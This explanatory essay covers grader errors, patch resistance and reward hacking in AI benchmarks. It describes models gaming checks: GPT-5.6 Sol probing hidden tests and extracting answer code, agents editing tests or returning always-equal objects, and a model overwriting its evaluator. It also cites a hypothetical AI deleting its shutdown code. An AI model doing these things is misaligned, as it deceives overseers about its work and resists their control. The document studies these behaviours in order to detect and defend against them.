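In *Patch resistance*, an article on the website Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues that some problems are patch-resistant, meaning that most simple solutions would make them reappear somewhere else. He doesn't claim that such problems are unsolvable. He is writing about the goals of AI systems, but his argument also applies to graders, because a grader determines what a model is rewarded for in training.

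Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains how this could happen. Suppose an AI chooses whichever plan scores highest under a goal U₁, and the best plan it can find, X₁, is bad. The programmers add a penalty for plans like X₁, which gives a new goal U₂. Plans that resemble X₁ probably score almost as well under U₁, and those that fall just outside the penalty keep their full score under U₂. The AI may behave well for a while, until it can consider more plans and finds X₂, which closely resembles X₁.

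In Yudkowsky's example, an AI with the goal of human happiness plans to give people heroin. When the programmers forbid heroin, it switches to cocaine. When they forbid every listed drug, it starts designing a new one. After they forbid it to administer drugs at all, it considers paying people to administer them.

The argument has three preconditions. The AI must be searching for whatever satisfies a criterion, so that blocking one result leads it to another. The domain must be too rich for anyone to check all the neighbours of a blocked plan. The programmers must be unable to specify exactly what they value. In noughts and crosses, someone who bans the centre square can check the other eight and confirm that none is equivalent. Chess is far too large for such a check, but programmers can define winning exactly, so they don't have to keep patching the program's test for a good position.

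Yudkowsky traces most patch resistance to one of two sources. The first is that some actions help with almost any goal. An AI can usually achieve more if nobody shuts it down, so it might delete its shutdown code and, if penalised for that, write a function that restarts it afterwards. The second is that the intended behaviour may be too complicated for a short description. He compares this with early attempts to give computers common sense. Researchers using formal logic needed more and more special rules for exceptions, such as that a burglar alarm suggests a burglar unless there has just been an earthquake. Causal models later covered these exceptions with one compact structure. If a suitable structure exists, finding it can end the need for further patches.

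The computer scientist Douglas Lenat reported an early real case. His program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval war game and found a powerful tactic in which warships served as the fleet's fuel tenders and swapped places with damaged ships at the front. The organisers changed the rules to slow the swap. Lenat wrote that the changes created more loopholes than they removed, including one in which a damaged ship sank itself to keep the rest of the fleet manoeuvrable.

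A task from SETA followed the same course for several rounds, then stopped. The agent has to repair a program that shuts down other programs, called workers, giving them time to finish and using force if they don't respond. Zeng and colleagues recorded these attacks and repairs:

1. The attacker wrote log entries claiming that the workers had shut down. The fixer made the verifier watch the workers themselves.
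2. The attacker rewrote the stubborn worker so that it shut down without force. The fixer added a check that this worker stayed alive until shortly before the deadline.
3. The attacker started impostors under the workers' names. The fixer made the verifier check how each worker behaved.
4. The attacker generated replacements that imitated this behaviour. The fixer took away the submission's permission to modify the original workers.

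The first three repairs added checks, which the attacker found other ways to satisfy. The last repair also removed a capability that the submission didn't need. After that repair, three more attacks by the loop's attacker failed, as did three by Opus 5, whose attacks had all succeeded before the loop. Opus 5's honest attempts all still passed.

Yudkowsky recommends a similar change in general, letting an AI act only within approved categories instead of banning bad plans one by one. The October loop has an approved list of files that may pass from the agent to the grader. When Zeng and colleagues froze the list in its broad initial form, Opus 5's verifier-aware success rate ended at 86.6% instead of 63.1%.

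A researcher commenting on *Nearest unblocked strategy* agreed with most of the argument but doubted that anyone would build a system to maximise a goal with improvised penalties, because the design looked hopeless. Training a model against a verifier that developers patch after each exploit comes close to that design.

### Learning the rule behind the patches

One reply to Yudkowsky is that a system could treat its patches as examples of a general rule. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase and its owner forbids it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and later a red one, and the owner forbids those too. After three prohibitions, a system that learns from examples might conclude that it shouldn't break any vases, and perhaps that it should be careful with other fragile things. Even the first prohibition requires some generalisation, since the robot has to recognise a white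 vase in any room and any light.

A judge retrained on a few hundred worthless answers can learn to reject other worthless answers. Several rules fit the same examples, though, and the system may learn the wrong one. Retraining works best if the intended rule is simpler than the alternatives. But if a person rewards an AI by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may be a simpler rule than the one the person intended.

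Redwood's filter for violent text may have learned the wrong rule, if Ziegler was right that it had picked up the style of the contractors' attacks. More examples from the same contractors wouldn't have taught it to distinguish violence from that style, but examples of the same injuries written in other styles might have.

### Patches that carry over

The hardening researchers make a more practical case, which requires only that a patch block attacks beyond the one that prompted it, not that it express the whole intended standard. Zhong and colleagues tested whether patches transfer from one task to another and from a weak attacker to a stronger one.

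On KernelBench, fixers working on 45 tasks made 171 changes to the shared pool of defences. The final verifier for matrix multiplication contained parts of 15 of these changes, from 13 tasks, and none had been written for matrix multiplication. For example, one defence ran the reference program and the submission in separate processes, and another made the random inputs unpredictable.

When the attacker in the loop couldn't read the verifier's code, the pool made hardening much more effective. Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks with published exploits succeeded 52% of the time after hardening without the pool and 6% of the time after hardening with it. For Opus 4.7's attacks without hints, the figures were 61% and 6%. Gemini 3 Flash, a weaker model, wrote all the patches.

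Zhong and colleagues limit their claim to tasks that share grading code, as all the KernelBench tasks do. Terminal-Bench tasks share much less of it. In a comparison on those tasks, the loop with verifier access cut the success rate of published exploits from 56.2% to 45.9%, and adding the pool lowered it to 39.5%.

### What each view predicts about fresh attacks

Patch resistance predicts that new attacks will succeed after a patch, often by methods close to the old ones, and most rows of the table fit this. It also predicts that patches will hold up less well against a more capable attacker. Yudkowsky expects anything that developers patched until it worked at one level of capability to fail badly at a much higher level. Claude Sonnet 5.5 beat far more of the same SWE-bench tests than Sonnet 4, but the two models are too close in ability to test his claim properly.

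The argument implies no particular rate of decline in errors, so a slow decline doesn't refute it. A more serious problem for a strong version is that some repairs stopped every attack researchers tried. BenchJack found nothing more on WebArena and OSWorld after three rounds. Opus 5 could originally exploit 295 tasks without hints across the three benchmarks that Zeng and colleagues hardened, and 201 of these tasks withstood three further attempts after the hardening. Three failed attempts are only limited evidence that a repair worked, because an attack that succeeds 63% of the time has a one in twenty chance of failing three times in a row.

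A grader that learns the general rule from its patches should resist new attacks, even ones that look unlike its training examples. Results from the retrained judges only partly support this. Qwen3-30B mostly learned to reject empty answers too, but new strings still fooled it on about a tenth of problems. For Omni-Judge, the variety of the training strings mattered more than their number, as one would expect if the examples have to rule out competing rules.

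The hardening researchers predict that patches will also reduce the success of stronger attackers that took no part in the loop. On Terminal-Bench, verifier-aware success did fall for each of the three stronger models, by 33 to 43 percentage points. But the final rates were still 40% to 63%, and those on KernelBench were even higher.

These views are partly compatible. A patch that removes a shared cause can stop untried attacks, while a patch that detects one exploit doesn't stop similar ones. Most of the studies don't classify their patches this way, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from each kind.

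### When repair can end

For repair to end in a complete grader, three conditions have to hold:

- The standard is finite or exactly specified, and a program can decide whether each permitted submission meets it. Rice's theorem rules this out for most questions about arbitrary programs, unless the grader restricts what people may submit or asks for a proof.
- The submission can't alter the grader or the evidence it uses.
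- The grader observes everything the standard depends on.

When all three conditions hold, a designer can in principle write an exact check, and the attacker's skill no longer matters. The check may still contain mistakes, but people can find and fix them without revising the standard.

Even if one of the conditions fails, repair can still end if the attacker is limited. Suppose an attacker can produce only 50 different exploits, and each patch blocks at least one without opening or reopening any others. The attacker will run out after at most 50 patches. This no longer holds if patches add faults, as they did on KernelBench, or if the attacker learns new methods. The attacker's access must also be limited. Zhong and colleagues exclude developers who secretly give their own model the answers, since no change to a verifier can stop someone who controls the software that runs it.

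The sorting programs made of fixed compare-and-swap steps meet all three conditions for lists of a given length. So does a function of two 8-bit numbers that the grader tests on every input in isolation. A Lean proof of a carefully reviewed statement nearly meets them. Its standard is exact and the proof contains all the evidence, but the bugs of summer 2026 showed that a submission could sometimes exploit the kernel. The verified middle part of CompCert also nearly meets them if the formal descriptions of the languages are right.

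KernelBench only partly meets the conditions. People can specify the function a program should compute and the acceptable rounding error, but the verifier has to run the submitted program to measure its speed, so it can't be fully isolated from the submission. WebArena and OSWorld isolate the verifier well, but their task descriptions rarely list every change an agent mustn't make. SWE-bench lacks a complete standard for correct behaviour whenever an issue leaves the desired behaviour open.

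An image classifier receives every pixel, but its standard is what people would recognise, and nobody can write that down exactly. Judges and reward models that grade open-ended text have the same difficulty. A judge is also hard to isolate from the submission, because it must read it, usually in the same stretch of text as its instructions. Adversarial testing of these graders can end only relative to a bounded attacker. Testing of the 8-billion-parameter reward model reached that point after two rounds, against one method of attack.

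Large programs vary too much for one conclusion to cover them all. When a program's behaviour has no exact specification, testers can only show that it rarely fails in a stated kind of use.

### Who grades the audit?

Almost every error count in the table depends on another grader. GPT-5.6 Sol decided which attacks on Terminal-Bench were exploits. Yu and colleagues had three language models vote on whether an altered fix was equivalent to the reference. If the three models' errors were as correlated as the errors of Kohli's nine judges, their votes would count as only about 1.7 independent votes.

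The auditor can also have less evidence than the grader it is checking. In the October loop, a judge decides whether the attacker cheated. It sees the task's instructions, the reward, a summary of the attack and, when available, the last 3,000 characters of the verifier's output, so it may miss an exploit that the summary leaves out.

A small error rate in the audit matters more as the grader improves. Suppose a grader has accepted 10,000 submissions, of which 100 are wrong, and an auditor flags 90% of the wrong ones and 2% of the right ones. The auditor then makes 90 correct flags and 198 mistaken ones, so about two thirds of its flags are mistaken. Even if repair then removed every real error, the auditor would still flag about 200 of the next 10,000 accepted submissions. A loop that patched everything the auditor flagged would never stop, and each further patch would make the grader reject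 correct work.

A second auditor can check the first one's flags, but it makes errors too. Further checking can settle the question only if it reaches a verdict that doesn't depend on another fallible grader of the same kind. Without a proof or a submission built to have a known verdict, people have to judge, and their agreement is evidence about the intended standard only if they understand the task and haven't made the same mistake.

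Whether a grader has made an error sometimes depends on a standard that people have to choose. Zhong and colleagues counted a KernelBench attack as successful only if it reported a speedup of at least 12x. They chose this threshold over 10x because a few submissions with speedups between 10x and 12x gained speed by calculating less precisely, which they considered arguably legitimate. Another team could reasonably count those submissions as exploits and report a higher error rate for the same verifier. The two teams could resolve that disagreement with a written rule about acceptable precision, but not by running more attacks.

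## Evaluating and training with a grader known to be incomplete

A developer who can't remove every error from a grader may still be able to estimate how much the errors distort a score. Suppose a system solves a share θ of a benchmark's tasks, and the grader accepts a share ρ⁺ of its wrong submissions and rejects a share ρ⁻ of its right ones. The formula for noisy verdicts in training then gives the pass rate p that the benchmark reports:

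p = θ(1 − ρ⁻) + (1 − θ)ρ⁺

Solving for θ gives a correction:

θ = (p − ρ⁺)/(1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to judges and estimates both error rates from a calibration set, which is a sample of submissions that people have also graded.

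Take ρ⁺ = 20% and ρ⁻ = 10%. An observed score of 60% corrects to (0.60 − 0.20)/0.70, or 57.1%.

Suppose a second system exploits the grader. It solves only 50% of the tasks, and the grader accepts 90% of its correct submissions and 40% of its wrong ones. Its observed score is 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 65%, so it ranks first. Correcting this score with the first system's error rates gives 64.3%, which keeps the wrong system ahead and widens its lead from 5 points to 7. Correcting it with the second system's own error rates gives 50%.

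If the grader's false-positive rate for a system is higher than the borrowed rate by δ, the corrected score is too high by (1 − θ)δ/J, where J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ is calculated from the borrowed rates. Here that is 0.50 × 0.20/0.70, or 14.3 points. A poor grader has a small J, which makes the error larger for the same δ. Anyone comparing systems therefore has to measure the grader's error rates on each system.

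### Corrections that made a comparison worse

The same failure turned up in real data that Fiedler (2026) analysed in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, and the judge Mistral Large graded them. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Estimate | Mathematics | Biology |
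|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Correction with shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Correction with separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++ | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. Using the same error rates for both models produced a confident result in the wrong direction. Using separate rates removed the false confidence, but dividing by Gemma's near-zero J made the interval too wide to be useful.

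PPI++ avoids that division. It starts with the share of right answers in the human-graded sample, then adjusts it according to how far the judge's pass rate on the remaining answers differs from its pass rate on the sample. In biology, PPI++ got the direction of the difference between the models right but overstated its size. In mathematics, the two models' values of J were close enough that the difference could be chance, yet the shared correction still produced a false lead for Qwen. Failing to find a difference in J is therefore weak grounds for applying the same error rates to both models.

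This kind of correction doesn't help when the grader flags no defects. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that carry out transactions in live use, a grader flagged none in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. With no defects flagged, the formula estimates a defect rate of zero or below for any grader better than chance.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR counted such runs:

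| Runs with detected cheating count as | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting the runs in which Sol cheated as failures assumes it couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, and counting them as successes assumes it could. Leaving them out assumes that its other runs are representative, and it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Any cheating that METR missed counts as a success under all three rules.

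The choice also changes how Sol ranks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the 11.3-hour estimate roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that Claude Mythos Preview had earlier reached at least 16 hours, so Sol ranks either below Mythos Preview or far above it. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, so estimates in that range are unstable.

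METR did not call any of the three numbers robust. It judged that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. Publishing all three estimates was more informative than choosing one because readers could see that the ranking depended on a counting rule.

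### Errors in 42% of FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems with definite answers, had errors of another kind. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a correction released on 12 June 2026. Epoch AI fixed 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

Epoch AI had expected far fewer errors. Its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) repeated an original estimate that 7% of problems had errors, and put known uncorrected errors at 2%. By then, models had together solved 57% of the problems in the main tiers at least once. Allowing for errors in 10% of problems, the article concluded that about 20% were probably beyond the models of the time. Given the later error count, many of the unsolved problems may have been faulty rather than too hard, though a model can sometimes pass a faulty problem.

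FrontierMath answers are usually large integers or complicated expressions, so a grader with a wrong reference answer rejects nearly every correct solution and rarely accepts a wrong one. Such errors lower every model's score. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the correction raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly similar. The old scores therefore understated what models could do but were still a reasonable guide to which model was better. With Sol, the ranking was also in doubt, because models differ in how often they cheat.

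### Auditing passes and failures

The most direct way to measure a grader's errors on one system is to have people regrade a random sample of its passes and another of its failures, without seeing the grader's verdicts. If a share a of the passes is wrong and a share b of the failures is right, then

θ = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

Regrading a sample of each system's passes and failures avoids the need for error rates taken from elsewhere. For the system that exploits the grader in the earlier example, about 31% of passed submissions are incorrect and 14% of failed ones are correct. On a large benchmark, regrading 200 passes and 200 failures would estimate its true score as 50%, give or take 4.5 points. The same audit of the first system would give 57.1%, give or take 3.5 points. The difference is 7.1 points, give or take 5.7, which is just enough to reverse the ranking. At 15 minutes per submission,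 the 800 reviews would take 200 hours, and halving the margins would take four times as long. To show only that few passes are wrong, the rule of three gives the number to check.

Error rates measured on a small sample can be too uncertain to correct a grader's results precisely. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers of the same paper were similar. On human-labelled pairs, the judge recognised 61 of 70 similar ones and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Three errors in 94 are compatible with a true false-positive rate anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%. If the judge then labelled 5% of new pairs similar, the corrected figure could be anywhere from zero to about 5%. The study included this uncertainty in its published intervals by resampling the error rates, under the stated assumption that they were the same across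 all 65,704 pairs.

Auditing a larger sample doesn't remove disagreement among the auditors. When two members of Luo and colleagues' team labelled runs to check the study's judges, the same person was harsher every time they disagreed. The study examined only runs that the benchmarks had passed, so it couldn't detect correct work that they had rejected.

Testing a grader on submissions whose correct verdict is known can reveal some faults before any system runs. Zhang, Bai and colleagues used a benchmark's verdicts as labels only after testing its verifier this way. The verifier had to accept the reference solution, reject some wrong ones and give the same verdicts in three runs. They also deleted checks from the verifier to see whether the verdict on any test submission would change. This takes much less human time than an audit, but the wrong submissions were simple, such as an empty fix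 or the reference fix with one line missing, so the verifier could still accept a different kind of exploit.

### Tasks with no honest solution

If nobody can pass a task honestly, every pass reveals an exploit. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built such tasks for *ImpossibleBench* from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. They used a language model to make the tests contradict the task description. In "one-off" tasks, a test that expected f(2) to equal 4 might be changed to expect 5. In "conflicting" tasks, the tests required both 4 and 5. The instructions told the agent to follow the description and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong.

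For SWE-bench, the researchers checked that the reference fix and an empty fix both failed the new tests. This removed 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They could not run a similar check on LiveCodeBench because they had no standard solutions for it.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that checked for the specific test inputs, counted its own calls so that it could return different outputs for the same input, or returned an object that compares as equal to anything.

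The wording of the instructions made a large difference on conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. GPT-5's pass rate on them ranged from 92% under looser instructions to 1% under the strictest, while scores on the original tasks barely changed. The loosest version also told the model to pass all the tests, so some of those passes may be a fair response to a contradictory request, but the rate stayed above 85% without that phrase. Strict wording helped much less on SWE-bench. Letting models give up and ask for human help worked better there, cutting the pass rate on conflicting tasks from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3, though it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

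A benchmark designer can mix in impossible tasks with little effort and measure how often a model exploits the grader, without needing a judge. A model has less reason to cheat on a task it can solve, so this rate can't be read as the share of ordinary passes that are exploits. Impossible tasks also can't reveal accidental false positives, such as an honest fix with a bug that the tests miss.

### Private and renewed tests

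Hiding the tests cut cheating in ImpossibleBench to almost zero, but it also lowered scores on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored honest performance and stopped agents from editing them, though agents could still write code for particular test cases. Separating the grader from the agent blocked most published exploits on Terminal-Bench, but it also can't stop a submission from fitting tests the agent has read. Hidden tests don't stay secret if an agent can probe the grader with repeated submissions, as Sol did.

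Secrecy also makes errors harder to find, since fewer people can check the questions. Epoch AI has published only 12 of the 338 FrontierMath problems. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset of it, so the problems aren't equally private for every developer.

New tests guard against scores inflated by models that have already seen the old ones. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The gain from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems. Researchers still dispute the cause, but one possible cause is that the model had memorized MATH-500 problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. However, new problems may differ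 in difficulty and contain errors of their own.

### Reading transcripts

Impossible tasks can also be used to test monitors, which are language models that read transcripts and look for cheating. Monitors caught 86% to 89% of the exploits on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. If a monitor with the SWE-bench catch rate flagged 10% of passes, all of them correctly, the true share of exploits would be between 15% and 24%. This estimate assumes that the monitor's error rate carries over from other tasks and models, an assumption that can fail in the same way as a shared score correction.

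Human reviewers can investigate what a monitor flags, but reading long runs is slow, and actions alone may not reveal intent. METR could read Sol's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. METR commended OpenAI for not training against this reasoning, since such training would give a model an incentive to conceal its intentions. If concealment made cheating harder to detect, a low rate of detected cheating would not show that cheating was rare.

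### Versions, rescoring and retirement

Every repair to a benchmark changes what its scores mean, so benchmarks need version numbers. Epoch AI kept the first version of FrontierMath available and published new scores for a selection of earlier models. If a repair changes only the answer key or the tests, the maintainers can just regrade stored submissions. If it changes the instructions or the environment, they have to run the old models again, because those models never attempted the new task.

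A repair can also make a task harder. In one task that Luo and colleagues repaired, agents had to reconstruct a digital model of an industrial robot, but three models had instead found a published description of it online. After the researchers blocked network access, each model got three fresh attempts, and only one attempt, by Fable 5, passed. Scores fell both because the exploit was gone and because the task was more difficult. Luo and colleagues don't consider a repaired task ready for reuse until somebody has passed it legitimately.

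Retiring a benchmark makes sense once the uncertainty from grading is larger than the differences between leading systems. If two systems score 90% and 92% and the audits have margins of error of three points, the scores no longer show which is better. But retiring the benchmark ends a series of comparable results, and the replacement may be no better, as OpenAI found when it moved from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro.

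### Measuring rewards while the model changes

An audit of the grader done before training becomes outdated as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. In one study they cite, a weak judge graded medical answers against a rubric, and the share of newly credited criteria that it had credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65% during training. A stronger judge showed no such trend. Overall error rates can also hide large differences between easy and hard problems. Another verifier rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Measuring at the end may also be too late, because some training runs collapse early. Regrading 100 passes and 100 failures at each of ten checkpoints would take 2,000 reviews.

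A less resource-intensive way to detect a grader's failure is to run a second grader alongside it and never use the second grader's scores as the reward. When a model was rewarded for agreeing with its own majority answer, the reward's accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising. A trusted check on even a sample of answers would have revealed the decline.

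The second grader has to differ from the first in more than size, because responses that fool one judge can fool a stronger one too. If both graders use the same rubric, the second can also miss the rubric's flaws. After a model was trained with a strong judge and a rubric, judges who graded without the rubric preferred the original model's answers to the trained model's on 78.4% of prompts. The strong judge had applied the rubric well, but the rubric described good answers poorly.

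Some developers keep attacking their graders during training. According to Luo and colleagues, the makers of the model MiMo-V2.6 use an agent that tries known exploits on training environments, searches for new ones and helps tighten access. DeepSeek restricted access to files and networks after its agents looked for answers through unintended routes. Luo and colleagues give no success rate for later attacks in either case. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested defences against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

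One of those defences acts on the policy instead of the grader. Researchers tested it on the small model that had learned to overwrite its evaluator in almost every attempt. They identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanied cheating, and reduced the advantage of responses that showed it strongly. With this change, the model solved 12.0% of the problems instead of 1.2%, but still cheated on a quarter of its attempts.

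Patching the grader during training changes the reward, so a drop in reward afterwards may mean either that the policy has lost an exploit or that the grader now rejects good work. Keeping a second grader fixed helps distinguish the two.

### What to report

Fiedler's checklist for judges and Gupta and Joshi's protocol for training overlap, and METR's three estimates suggest a further item. A score from an imperfect grader should come with:

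- the grader's version and settings, and whether the score is raw or corrected;
- both error rates for each system, with intervals and the number of submissions people checked;
- the rule for counting detected exploits, and the score under other reasonable rules;
- the sources of uncertainty that the interval includes, such as the choice of tasks or the size of the audit.

A claim that a grader resists attack needs to state who attacked it, what they could see, how many attempts they had, how many succeeded, and how much correct work the grader now rejects. The number of attempts matters even when none succeeds. In one case reported by Luo and colleagues, one of seven attempts reached protected test code through an overlooked copy. After they deleted the copy, a fresh set of attempts by two models never reached the code. If each model made four attempts, and each attempt still had a one-in-seven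 chance of success without the repair, there was a 29% chance that all eight would fail anyway.

Luo and colleagues sum up the June study of attack and repair loops as "driving KernelBench attack success from 62% to 0%". With the missing information, the claim would read:

*Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 133 attacks on one KernelBench task, matrix multiplication, using descriptions of 15 published exploits. It could not see the verifier's code and got no feedback from the repaired version. Of these attacks, 62% succeeded against the original verifier and none against the final one, where success means a reported speedup of at least 12x. With 95% confidence, the success rate of such attacks is below about 2%. The final verifier accepts 98% of honest attempts, as the original did, after an additional repair to undo excessive strictness.*

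The short version is accurate, but someone who read only that might use a similar verifier to train a model that can inspect the verifier's code. In the October study, attackers who could inspect the code often beat the hardened KernelBench verifiers.
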